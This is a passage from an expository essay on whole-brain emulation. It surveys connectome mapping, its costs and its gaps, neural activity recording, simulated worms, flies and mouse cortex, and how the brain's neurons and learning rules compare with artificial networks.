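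The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such a copy an emulation. Like Rapaport, it distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs, but it adds that an emulation copies the brain's workings only down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary can simulate the writer by imitating their style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

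An emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its neurons at work, and a computer model that fits both. Researchers have made the most progress on the map.

### How researchers make a connectome

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system, or part of one, and of the synapses between them. To make one, researchers first treat a dead brain with chemicals that preserve its structure. They usually cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a hair, and image each slice with an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are 10 or 20 times smaller. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice.

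The software sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges pieces of different neurons. People find and correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. Schons, who led the brain emulation report, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron. A mouse neuron is much larger and has more branches, so proofreading one can take 40 hours or more.

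### From a worm to a fragment of human cortex

| Map | Published | Neurons | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | Whole nervous system |
| Male fruit fly | 2026 | about 166,700 | Whole central nervous system |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 0.2% of the brain |
| A cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 0.00007% of the brain |

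John White and colleagues spent 15 years mapping the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced neurons on printed images with coloured pens because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly from one cell to another. Their map combined images from five worms. Later work showed that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms, so a combined map may not match any real worm's connectome.

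The fruit fly map appeared in September 2026. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The 2024 map of a female fly covered only the brain. The new one also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace possible signal routes from the eyes to the legs.

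To make the connectome, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*) ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months, producing 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each 8 nanometres across. Proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. Schons's figure of half an hour per neuron implies a similar total of about 83,000 hours, or 42 years of full-time work.

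The map includes all the neurons but not all their connections. The software detected 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but Berg and colleagues could link both the sender and the receiver to a proofread neuron for only 40.1% of them, about 125 million. They had proofread every fragment with more than 100 connections, which left many smaller ones unattached. The software also missed about a fifth of the synapses in the samples they checked. These gaps are less serious than they sound, because neurons often connect through several synapses. The map's roughly 25.6 million connected pairs average five traced synapses each, so missed synapses are more likely to leave a weak connection off the map than a strong one.

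Male and female flies court and fight very differently, yet fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male brain are found only in males or differ in form from their female counterparts. Most of these neurons are in regions involved in making decisions and controlling behaviour. A copy of a brain with only a few wiring errors could therefore behave quite differently from the original if the errors were in regions like these.

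Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that a related study traced connections from the fly's taste receptors to the circuits for swallowing and walking. One of the study's researchers called the result a "hypothesis-generation tool". It helps biologists choose which neurons to experiment on, but they still need the experiments to find out what those neurons do.

Maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. The MICrONS project mapped a piece of mouse visual cortex, in which software detected 523 million synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of the map's neurons. The researchers also recorded neural activity in the same tissue, which makes the map more useful for building models.

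The human map covers a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, from the side of the brain. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, or 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so the fragment's share is:

1 / 1,400,000 ≈ 0.0000007 = 0.00007%

Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure in their text. One of their tables gives 0.000001%, which must be a mistake, because the brain would then have a volume of 100 litres. Researchers had fully proofread only 104 of the fragment's neurons, about one for every 800 million neurons in a human brain.

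### The cost of a larger map

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But at $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion. Mammal neurons are more expensive, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require cutting the full cost to about one cent per neuron.

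Storing the images would also be a problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.4 × 10^21 voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill 2.8 billion one-terabyte drives.

New methods may reduce these costs. Google's PATHFINDER software learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of proofread examples, and rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce 40 hours to half an hour. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge tissue up to 20 times, so researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels to make neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart.

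If such methods make proofreading almost automatic, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars at most. Simple extrapolation puts the cost of the first human connectome at about $100 billion. No one has yet tested these methods on a whole mammal brain at the resolution required, so both figures are uncertain.

### An atlas of cell types

Electron microscope images show a neuron's shape and contacts, but contain little information about which chemicals it uses or which receptors it has. Researchers can get some of that information from a cell atlas, which classifies cells by the genes they use.

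In November 2026, researchers from 55 institutions published an atlas of the basal ganglia, a group of regions deep in the brain that help with movement, habits and decisions. They analysed more than 25 million cells from humans, macaques and marmosets, according to Europa Press' *Un mapa de 25 millones de células cerebrales* (2026). One technique measured the activity of nearly every gene in a cell but did not preserve its location. Another recorded the cell's position but measured only hundreds of selected genes. A third showed which parts of the cell's DNA were open for use.

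Researchers can combine these results to compare cell types across species. The marmoset atlas is useful because a marmoset's brain is more like a human's than a mouse's is, and it weighs only about eight grams, so mapping all of it is practical. Fenna Krienen of Princeton University compared the work to version "1.0, or 0.1" of the Human Genome Project. The researchers still have to map the rest of the brain.

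A cell atlas doesn't show which individual cells connect, so it can't replace a connectome. Someone building a model could use the atlas to estimate how a neuron of a certain type behaves and the connectome to see where its signals might go.

### Recording a living brain

Even with a complete map and a full list of cell types, researchers would have to check a model against what real neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded the individual pulses, or spikes, of single neurons across the whole brain of any animal. They count a recording as whole-brain if it includes more than 90% of the neurons at once. The closest attempts have recorded about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, both too slowly to capture every spike.

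Most of these recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters, which happens when a neuron is active. A microscope can then film up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. But it typically takes only 1 to 30 images a second, while some neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. Electrodes can time each firing to the millisecond, but they usually pick up only hundreds or a few thousand nearby neurons.

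Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements a second from every neuron, or 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Current optical methods can measure a million neurons about 20 times a second. That is about 20 million measurements a second, 700 times too few for the mouse and 860,000 times too few for the human. A faster camera wouldn't be enough, because light also penetrates less than a millimetre into brain tissue.

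Recording neurons is also difficult in small animals. A worm has few neurons, but its head can swing by nearly twice its own width in a second, and software loses track of which neuron is which. The best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons.

Dead tissue can be preserved while researchers slice and photograph it, but a living brain moves and can survive only limited exposure to light. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect wiring maps of large brains to become possible long before full recordings of their activity. They suggest measuring both wiring and activity in small animals, learning how activity depends on wiring, and using that to infer activity in larger brains. Researchers have started to do this with a zebrafish larva, recording some 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours and then scanning the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons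 calls extending this approach to mammals speculative.

### Why wiring is not enough

A map may not show whether a connection makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, and neuron C has six, all equally strong. If A and C both excite B, their combined effect is +16. If only C inhibits B, the effect is +4, and if only A does, it is −4. All three circuits could look much the same under an electron microscope.

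*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals spread between a worm's neurons. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time and calcium imaging to see which others responded. By combining results from 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They found reliable evidence of a signal in 1,310 of those pairs, about 6%.

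They then used the connectome to predict the responses. Their computer model included indirect routes through other neurons as well as direct connections, and estimated from gene activity which connections were excitatory. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to have stronger real ones, so the wiring was informative. But the overall agreement was poor. They measured it with:

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

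A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The predictions from the connectome scored below 0, so always guessing the average would have given smaller squared errors.

Randi and colleagues next used a computer to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections that were missing from the map. The predictions improved but were still poor, so the map was evidently leaving out something else.

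A worm's wiring doesn't fully predict how its neurons respond to one another, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. Worms with a mutation that disrupts much of this signalling had fewer functional connections, and their neurons' responses matched the wiring somewhat better. These signals can act in less than a second and can reverse the effect expected from a synapse. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY at their synapse, but excites it overall because of chemicals called neuropeptides.

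The experiment was limited because the worms couldn't move and the genetic changes it required left them less active than usual. The predictions also relied on standard assumptions about how neurons respond, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did, which is good evidence that the measurements contain information missing from the map.

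Researchers may also be able to map some of the missing signals. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft network of "wireless" connections, based on which neurons produce each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. But such a network shows only which neurons could signal to which others, and researchers would again have to measure what the signals do.

### Simulated worms

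People have been trying to simulate *C. elegans* for decades. In Asterisk, a researcher working on the problem describes a Japanese model from 2004 that responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else. Its makers didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. Many different sets of values might produce the same movement, so the model was closer to a simulation than an emulation.

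OpenWorm, which started around 2011, aimed to build a complete, realistic simulation of a worm. Its virtual body can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons sent signals to the muscles but got no feedback from the senses. The developers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out of neurons, so they had to use values from other species. David Dalrymple, who ran a parallel project, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

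A more recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), does include feedback. It has 136 neurons modelled in detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. The properties of its synapses were again chosen to match recorded activity. The model omits more than half the worm's neurons and has been tested only on this behaviour.

Another approach ignores the biology and trains an artificial neural network on recordings of neural activity. Using data from 284 worms, Quilee Simeon and colleagues could predict activity for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Their error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time they doubled the training data. If that continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take roughly 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would predict the neurons' activity without reproducing the mechanisms that cause it.

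*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The model can be compared directly with the measurements of Randi and colleagues, which is a stricter test than checking whether a virtual worm looks realistic. But it doesn't cover the whole nervous system, and there is still no accepted emulation of a worm 40 years after the first map.

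### Simulated flies

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly brain that used the wiring of a female fly's brain and gave every neuron the same kind of simple rule for adding up its inputs. Even with this simple rule, when they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, as it does in real flies. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming.

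The wiring evidently contains a lot of information about these circuits. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model couldn't learn, fly or court a mate. Shiu has stressed how simplified the model is. Its success doesn't contradict the results from worms, because predicting which neurons take part in a well-defined reflex is easier than predicting how strongly every neuron responds to every other.

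After the male map came out, independent developers connected a simulation of it to the video game *DOOM*. They turned the game's brightness and colours into signals for visual neurons, and the activity of other neurons into commands to move and shoot. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* cautions that this wasn't a digital fly playing a game, because the developers had decided which neurons controlled which commands. When a simulation lacks a realistic body and senses, it is hard to tell how much of its behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from choices like these.

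### Simulating a mammal's brain

The most famous attempt to simulate a human brain, the Human Brain Project, began in 2013, long before anyone had a fly connectome. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said in 2009 that scientists could build a human brain within ten years, secured about €1 billion for it from the European Union. Many researchers considered the plan unrealistic at the time, and according to Asterisk, the project failed to meet its ambitious but vague goals. It ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain, though it produced brain atlases and shared computing tools.

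A year later, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, mostly because of the time needed to move signals between chips. The researchers had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the detailed wiring was largely guesswork. They also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, far fewer than real neurons have.

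In November 2025, the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, announced a more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, and contained almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron was divided into many compartments, so the model could simulate changes in voltage along the neuron's branches, whereas simpler models treat a neuron as a single point.

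The simulation showed a cortex at rest. It had no body to control, and the announcement doesn't report any learning or behaviour. The researchers used databases of cell types and of connections between brain regions, since nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's cortex. The announcement's term "virtual copy" seems too strong, because the model's individual connections don't come from any particular mouse. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation "only the first step".

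These projects suggest that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a basic simulation. Schons points out that a computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many neurons as a worm has. Researchers still can't emulate the worm because they don't know which values to give the model neurons, and a faster computer wouldn't supply those values.

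### How far away a human emulation is

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva could arrive within three to eight years with about $100 million in funding. His optimistic estimates are about $1 billion for a mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions of dollars for a human one by the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave similar dates, but one of its researchers had helped write the brain emulation report, so this isn't independent confirmation.

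The human estimate also depends on mapping becoming cheaper than Schons's own extrapolation suggests, because he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The failed predictions about worms are another reason for caution. But the tools have improved greatly since then, and the worm researcher who wrote in Asterisk believes an accurate simulation is finally possible.

AI could speed up parts of the work, as it already has with tracing neurons. Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole process as much, because researchers still have to prepare tissue, keep animals alive and wait for chemical reactions. If he is right, people working on other routes to AGI have at least two decades to reach it first.

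No existing model includes everything Schons considers necessary for an emulation: the wiring, realistic neural activity, some non-neuronal cells, the influence of hormones and similar chemicals, and changes in the wiring with experience. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it wouldn't have any one person's memories. It would have to learn almost everything it knew, which would require its makers to reproduce how synapses change as well as how they connect.

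## How the brain computes and learns

Neuroscientists know a great deal about how individual neurons and synapses behave, but they have no agreed account of how these cells and connections together produce learning or thought. This is a serious obstacle to copying the brain, but it may not matter to developers who train artificial networks, unless the brain relies on something those networks lack.

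### What one neuron computes

Researchers call the simple adding unit of an artificial network a point neuron, because it represents a whole cell as a single point. A real neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites. Neuroscientists agree that dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. They can produce their own electrical spikes, and the effect of one synapse can depend on activity at neighbouring synapses. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to the brain's computing power.

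Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network had to be to imitate it. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict, for every millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would fire. They first tried the method on a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, and a network with a single hidden unit could imitate it.

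Predicting when the simulated rat neuron would fire required a network with seven layers of 128 units each. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, the network scored the first higher 99.1% of the time. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so neighbouring synapses can strengthen one another's effects. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without these receptors in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

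ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, says that it took 600 to 900 point neurons to imitate one cortical neuron. This does not show that a brain is 900 times as powerful as its number of neurons suggests. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper limit, because training might have missed a smaller one. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their networks did nearly as well with four layers as with seven. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model that needed only a few thousand parameters, instead of millions, to match a simulated layer 5 neuron, because it had some features of real neurons built in, such as slowly fading memory.

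A neuron also has only one output. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* treats each branch as a point neuron that shares its output channel with the other branches, which usually loses information. Ten branches are therefore likely to be less useful than ten separate neurons. The hidden layers of the imitating network are also fixed, since they represent the cell's physical properties. In this picture, only the input weights change with learning.

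Human neurons may have abilities that rat neurons lack. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports an unfamiliar kind of dendritic spike in human brain tissue studied outside the body. An ordinary spike is all or nothing, but these spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as the input got stronger.

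Such a dendrite could compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A point neuron with a threshold can't do this. If its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is θ, it has to satisfy:

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, and 0 ≤ θ

The last condition keeps it silent when there is no input. But if both weights exceed a non-negative threshold, their sum must too, so the conditions contradict one another.

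Gidon et al. recorded the spikes in real tissue, but demonstrated XOR in a computer model based on them. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) simulated how well XOR would work with more realistic inputs. It worked when signals arrived at scattered times, whether the active synapses were close together or spread out, but failed when all the signals arrived at once. Nobody yet knows how often a working brain uses this ability. Matthew Larkum, one of Gidon's co-authors, said in a news report republished by ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, and that researchers lacked information about how they work when the whole brain is active.

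Beniaguev's networks imitated the simulated cell well using ordinary artificial units, so none of this shows that artificial networks can't do what neurons do. Complex neurons may instead mean that reproducing a brain takes more computation.

### Why the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation

Gradient descent requires the slope of the loss for every weight. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate these slopes. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

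Suppose an input x passes through two weights in a row, so that the output y is x × w₁ × w₂, and the loss is the squared difference from a target t. The slope for the first weight is:

∂L/∂w₁ = 2 × (y − t) × w₂ × x

The right change to w₁ depends on w₂. If x is 1, w₁ is 2, w₂ is 3 and the target is 9, the output is 6 and the slope is −18, so w₁ should go up. If w₂ were −3 instead, the output would be −6 and the slope +90, so w₁ should go down.

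A computer can read w₂ from memory, but a synapse has no known way of reading the strength of another synapse further along the path. The brain has many feedback connections, but for backpropagation they would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and nobody has found a mechanism that keeps them matched. Backpropagation also needs errors that can be positive or negative, and it isn't clear that neurons send them. Finally, it usually makes a forward pass and then a separate backward pass, but neurons don't obviously stop their other activity while corrections arrive.

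For these reasons, neuroscientists widely agree that the brain doesn't run backpropagation the way a computer does, but they disagree about whether it does something similar. In 2020, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that feedback connections could produce differences in neural activity that serve as approximate error signals.

The simplest alternative is a rule that uses only what is available at the synapse:

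change in w = η × (activity of the sender) × (activity of the receiver)

This is a form of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It can learn regularities in the inputs, but the formula has no term for whether the animal's behaviour succeeded. Neuroscientists call the resulting difficulty the credit assignment problem. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants that do their own jobs without knowing the colony's goals.

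One solution is to multiply the change by a third factor, such as the level of a chemical released after a reward. This is biologically plausible but slow in large networks, because if a thousand neurons vary their activity and the result improves, a signal sent to all of them doesn't distinguish the neurons that helped from those that didn't.

Other proposals give each neuron a more specific signal. In *feedback alignment*, errors travel back through fixed random connections, so the feedback connections don't have to copy the forward weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that this can work because the forward weights gradually change until the random feedback becomes useful. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. Later methods that learn suitable feedback connections have closed much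 of that gap.

Other proposals use the neuron's shape. Forward signals would arrive near the cell body and feedback on the apical dendrites, the branches that extend towards the brain's surface. A difference between the two could determine how the neuron changes.

Valerio Francioni and colleagues looked for such signals in a 2023 preprint. They trained mice to turn a picture on a screen using the activity of a few selected neurons. Activity in some of these neurons turned the picture towards the target, and activity in others turned it away. Signals in the dendrites differed between the two groups, as one would expect if each neuron were getting its own instructions. This is promising evidence against a single shared signal, but it doesn't show how the brain calculates the instructions or whether it can pass them through many layers.

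Some of the best evidence for error signals comes from the cerebellum, where fibres from the brainstem signal mistakes in movement. Researchers still disagree about how synapses respond to these signals. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* describes a proposed rule that contradicts the usual account, but says existing data on eye movements don't support the rule.

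### Different rules within one neuron

Even a single neuron may use more than one learning rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, used a microscope to follow individual synapses while mice learned a new behaviour. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen when active at the same time as nearby synapses, while those on the basal dendrites, which branch out around the cell body, tended to strengthen when active at the same time as the cell itself fired.

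The researchers then blocked the cells from firing. This reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones, so the difference was more than a correlation. The basal rule resembles Hebb's rule, but the apical rule doesn't depend on the cell's output, so a model that used Hebb's rule everywhere would be wrong about the apical dendrites.

An earlier experiment also suggested that the two kinds of branch learn differently. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the outermost apical branches responded more strongly to the sound, but the basal ones did not. Neither study explains what a neuron gains by having more than one learning rule, which Wright's team is now investigating.

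The timing needed to change a synapse also varies. In an experiment on cultured rat neurons, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo (1998) found that a synapse got stronger if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order was reversed. This typically takes many repetitions. But *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a rule in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, that needs only one long electrical event in a dendrite. That event can strengthen synapses that were active seconds before or after it, which might help explain how an animal can remember a place after one visit.

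Findings from brain slices may not carry over to living animals. *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns* notes that most evidence for lasting synaptic changes comes from slices that researchers stimulated with precise, repeated patterns, whereas activity in a living brain is much less regular. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* adds that learning can also change how easily a dendrite becomes excited, for example by altering its ion channels, and an emulation that only adjusted its synapses would miss these changes.

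### Memory, chemical signals and general intelligence

Researchers can identify cells that take part in a memory. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues labelled hippocampal neurons that were active when mice received shocks in one box. When they later activated the same neurons with light in a different box, the mice froze in fear. The experiment shows that activating those cells can bring back the fear, but not which physical change stores the memory. Most neuroscientists think the memory is stored in the strength and pattern of synapses, while a minority suspect that molecules inside the cell store part of it.

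The brain also learns continually, which developers cannot yet get large models to do reliably. According to an influential theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them later, so the cortex can learn from them slowly without losing what it already knows. Animals' brains do replay patterns of activity during sleep and rest. Engineers have copied the basic idea by mixing old examples into new training data. But the brain must somehow choose what to keep and replay, and nobody knows exactly how.

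Chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine influence large groups of neurons at once. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found in the 1990s that a monkey's dopamine neurons respond strongly to unexpected juice. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the light instead, and their activity drops if the juice doesn't come. This pattern closely resembles the correction in Sutton's temporal-difference formula, which compares the reward received, plus the reward now expected, with what the system expected before. Computer scientists had developed the formula without knowing about these dopamine responses. The match is one of the best cases of AI helping to explain the brain, although some researchers now think that dopamine signals which events cause rewards.

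General intelligence has no single location in the brain. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes more active during many kinds of difficult task. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) found that patients with more damage to these regions lost more of their ability to solve new problems, but damage to the language areas did not have this effect. Brain size matters only a little. A 2015 analysis of many studies put its correlation with intelligence test scores at 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation between people. These findings help locate the basis of general intelligence but don't explain how it works.

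### Is the cortex one general algorithm?

Different areas of the cortex look fairly similar, and most have six layers containing the same broad classes of neuron. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that all areas perform the same basic operation, and that the signals an area receives determine whether it deals with vision or touch.

Experiments on ferrets provide the most famous evidence. Mriganka Sur's group redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally relays sound, so the auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, and those that responded to similar angles grouped together, much as in the visual cortex. In another experiment, ferrets learned to go one way for a light and another way for a sound. When they saw a light only through the rewired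 pathway, they went the way they had learned for a light.

Experience also shapes brain areas that look specialised. Monkeys normally develop patches of cortex that respond strongly to faces. Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and the patches didn't form. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex can respond to touch when they read Braille.

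But the rewired ferrets did not see as well as normal ferrets, and the map of angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex. Damage from the surgery might explain this, or the auditory cortex might have built-in features that suit it to sound. Vision and hearing also both require the brain to find patterns in signals from an ordered sheet of receptors, so the experiment doesn't show that the auditory cortex could learn a very different task, such as planning a journey or understanding a sentence.

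Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that many famous cases of reorganisation involve the brain strengthening capacities it already had. For instance, an area that normally deals with vision may also have weak connections for touch, which become more important when someone loses their sight. On this view, an area's existing capacities limit the new jobs it can take on.

The cortex varies somewhat from area to area, both in the density of its neurons and in their types. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in a visual and a motor area of the mouse cortex. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron were found in only one. All areas could still use a common learning method with different settings, much as engineers change the size or shape of an artificial network for different tasks.

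The major brain areas are also in roughly the same places from person to person. Supporters of a built-in design see this as evidence, but this could also happen because nerves from the eyes and ears arrive in the same places in everyone.

The evidence seems to support a flexible common plan across the cortex, with important local differences. Researchers don't know whether that plan amounts to one algorithm, partly because nobody can write the algorithm down. Byrnes's hope that researchers will find a simple core of intelligence depends on this question. Even if he is right about the cortex, copying its algorithm might not be enough, because the cortex works with the hippocampus, the cerebellum and deeper regions that influence what an animal wants. A uniform cortex would also be consistent with the case for scaling, since a transformer is a general design too, and developers use much the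 same one for text, pictures and sound.

### Could neuroscience explain a microprocessor?

More data might settle many of these disputes, but only if researchers can interpret them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. They studied it as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

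Engineers can explain the chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, perhaps adds two numbers, and stores the result. Small circuits of transistors carry out each step. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods would lead to this explanation.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" analyzed a chip using far better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain. Other researchers had already photographed the chip and worked out the connections of all 3,510 transistors, the equivalent of a complete connectome, or map of a brain's wiring. A simulation based on this map gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. But when an algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections, the types reflected their places in the circuit, even though all the transistors are of one physical type.

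Jonas and Kording next disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected some games but not others. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed would be part of something like an adding circuit, though someone might conclude that it was a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

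The researchers also treated each transistor's switching on as if it were a neuron's spike. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those they examined was directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A method for working out which regions influence others found some real connections but missed an obvious one.

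Finally, they looked for a few underlying patterns in the activity of all the transistors together. Some of these patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are important parts of the chip, but finding them didn't explain how it processes information.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from a chip to a brain, because brains are noisier and have many kinds of cell. Their study also used mostly classic methods and covered only three complicated behaviours. If they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation, they might have learned more from disabling transistors. Neuroscientists try to design experiments like this, but even a simple task, such as reaching for an object, uses many parts of the brain.

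Neuroscience has had some successes, too. In the 1990s theorists proposed that animals keep track of which way they are facing with a ring of neurons, and that a patch of activity moves around the ring as the animal turns. About 20 years later, researchers found this arrangement in the fruit fly's brain, where the neurons form an actual ring. The researchers had a specific idea to test, which fits Jonas and Kording's view that the right structure would be fairly easy to confirm if someone could guess it.

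The chip also shows that a system can be copied without the kind of explanation these methods failed to find. Its wiring map was enough to build a perfect simulation because engineers knew how every transistor responds to its inputs. Researchers don't know this about a worm's neurons. By contrast, developers can already record and copy every number in a language model, but they still understand only a small part of how it works.

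### Do artificial networks end up working like brains?

If brains and artificial networks face similar problems, training might lead to similar solutions without anyone copying biology. To check for such similarities, researchers present the same pictures, sounds or sentences to a network and to people or animals. They then fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's internal activity, and test it on examples they did not use to fit it.

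In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports a similar result for sound. Networks trained to recognise speech predicted activity in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys, usually better than a standard model based on the sound's frequencies.

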